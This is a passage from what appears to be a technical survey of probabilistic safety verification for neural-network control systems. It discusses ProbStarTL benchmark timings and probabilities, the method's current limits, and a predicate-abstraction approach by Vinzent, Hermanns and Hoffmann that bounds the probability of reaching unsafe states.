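| 50 | 29.0 | 356.7 | 12.3 |

ProbStarTL took about 16 times as long for 50 steps as for 10. The time grew faster than the number of steps but far more slowly than exponentially, so the sets in this loop evidently did not multiply as they do in the stretching example.

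ProbStarTL gave a probability of 0.9512 for both bounds at every length. This is probably below 1 because of the input distribution, not because the system fails 5 per cent of the time. The neurosymbolic method found only positive robustness values, so every allowed initial state should satisfy the property, and the probability should equal the input probability. Four independent Gaussian inputs, each limited to within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, would have an input probability of 0.9512, although Tran and colleagues do not list the input distribution for this test.

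The comparison is good evidence that ProbStarTL is fast on this loop, but it provides little evidence about filtering, because Tran and colleagues give no threshold and the two bounds agree to four digits.

### Present limits

The published method requires a feedforward network with piecewise linear activation functions, a linear plant and a fixed number of discrete steps. A nonlinear plant would curve the boundaries of the sets, as a tanh neuron does. For example, a car model that includes air resistance is nonlinear because air resistance grows roughly with the square of the car's speed. The method can also miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps.

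Random disturbances at every step would add to the number of dimensions the verifier has to integrate over. A wind gust that follows a Gaussian distribution fits the ProbStar form, but each new gust needs its own coefficient, so 50 steps would add 50 dimensions.

Plant size seems to be less of an obstacle. Tran and colleagues verified temporal properties of nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, using Krylov subspace methods, which project a large system onto a much smaller one. These systems contain no network, so their sets never split and there is nothing to filter.

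### Refining a model instead of following sets

Policy predicate abstraction does not need a time limit. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) applies it to systems whose states consist of bounded integers and whose actions can have several random outcomes. The method looks for the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from any allowed starting state, whereas ProbStar analysis averages over a distribution of starting states.

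The method groups states according to whether they satisfy certain linear conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1. Its simplified model allows a transition from one group to another if any state in the first can reach the second under the network's control. The model includes every real behaviour and usually some impossible ones, so its highest probability of reaching an unsafe group is an upper bound on the real probability. For the lower bound, the algorithm collects paths to unsafe groups and checks whether the real system can follow all of them from the same starting state. If the check fails, it adds conditions that divide the groups more finely and tries again.

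Vinzent and colleagues also use a probability cut-off of 10⁻⁵, but it works differently from StarV's. It limits how long the algorithm keeps collecting improbable paths before refining the model, and it removes no probability from the upper bound. Because of small probabilities, the algorithm still had to collect more than 10,000 paths in eight of the 32 test problems, and six of those runs hit the limit of 12 hours or 4 GB of memory.

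The method narrowed the interval to 0.05 or less in 16 of the 32 problems. For one network that stacks four blocks, it placed the probability of failure between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. In 11 of the other problems, the interval was still more than 0.8 wide at the end. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers, which are not designed for neural networks, solved only one of the 32 problems.
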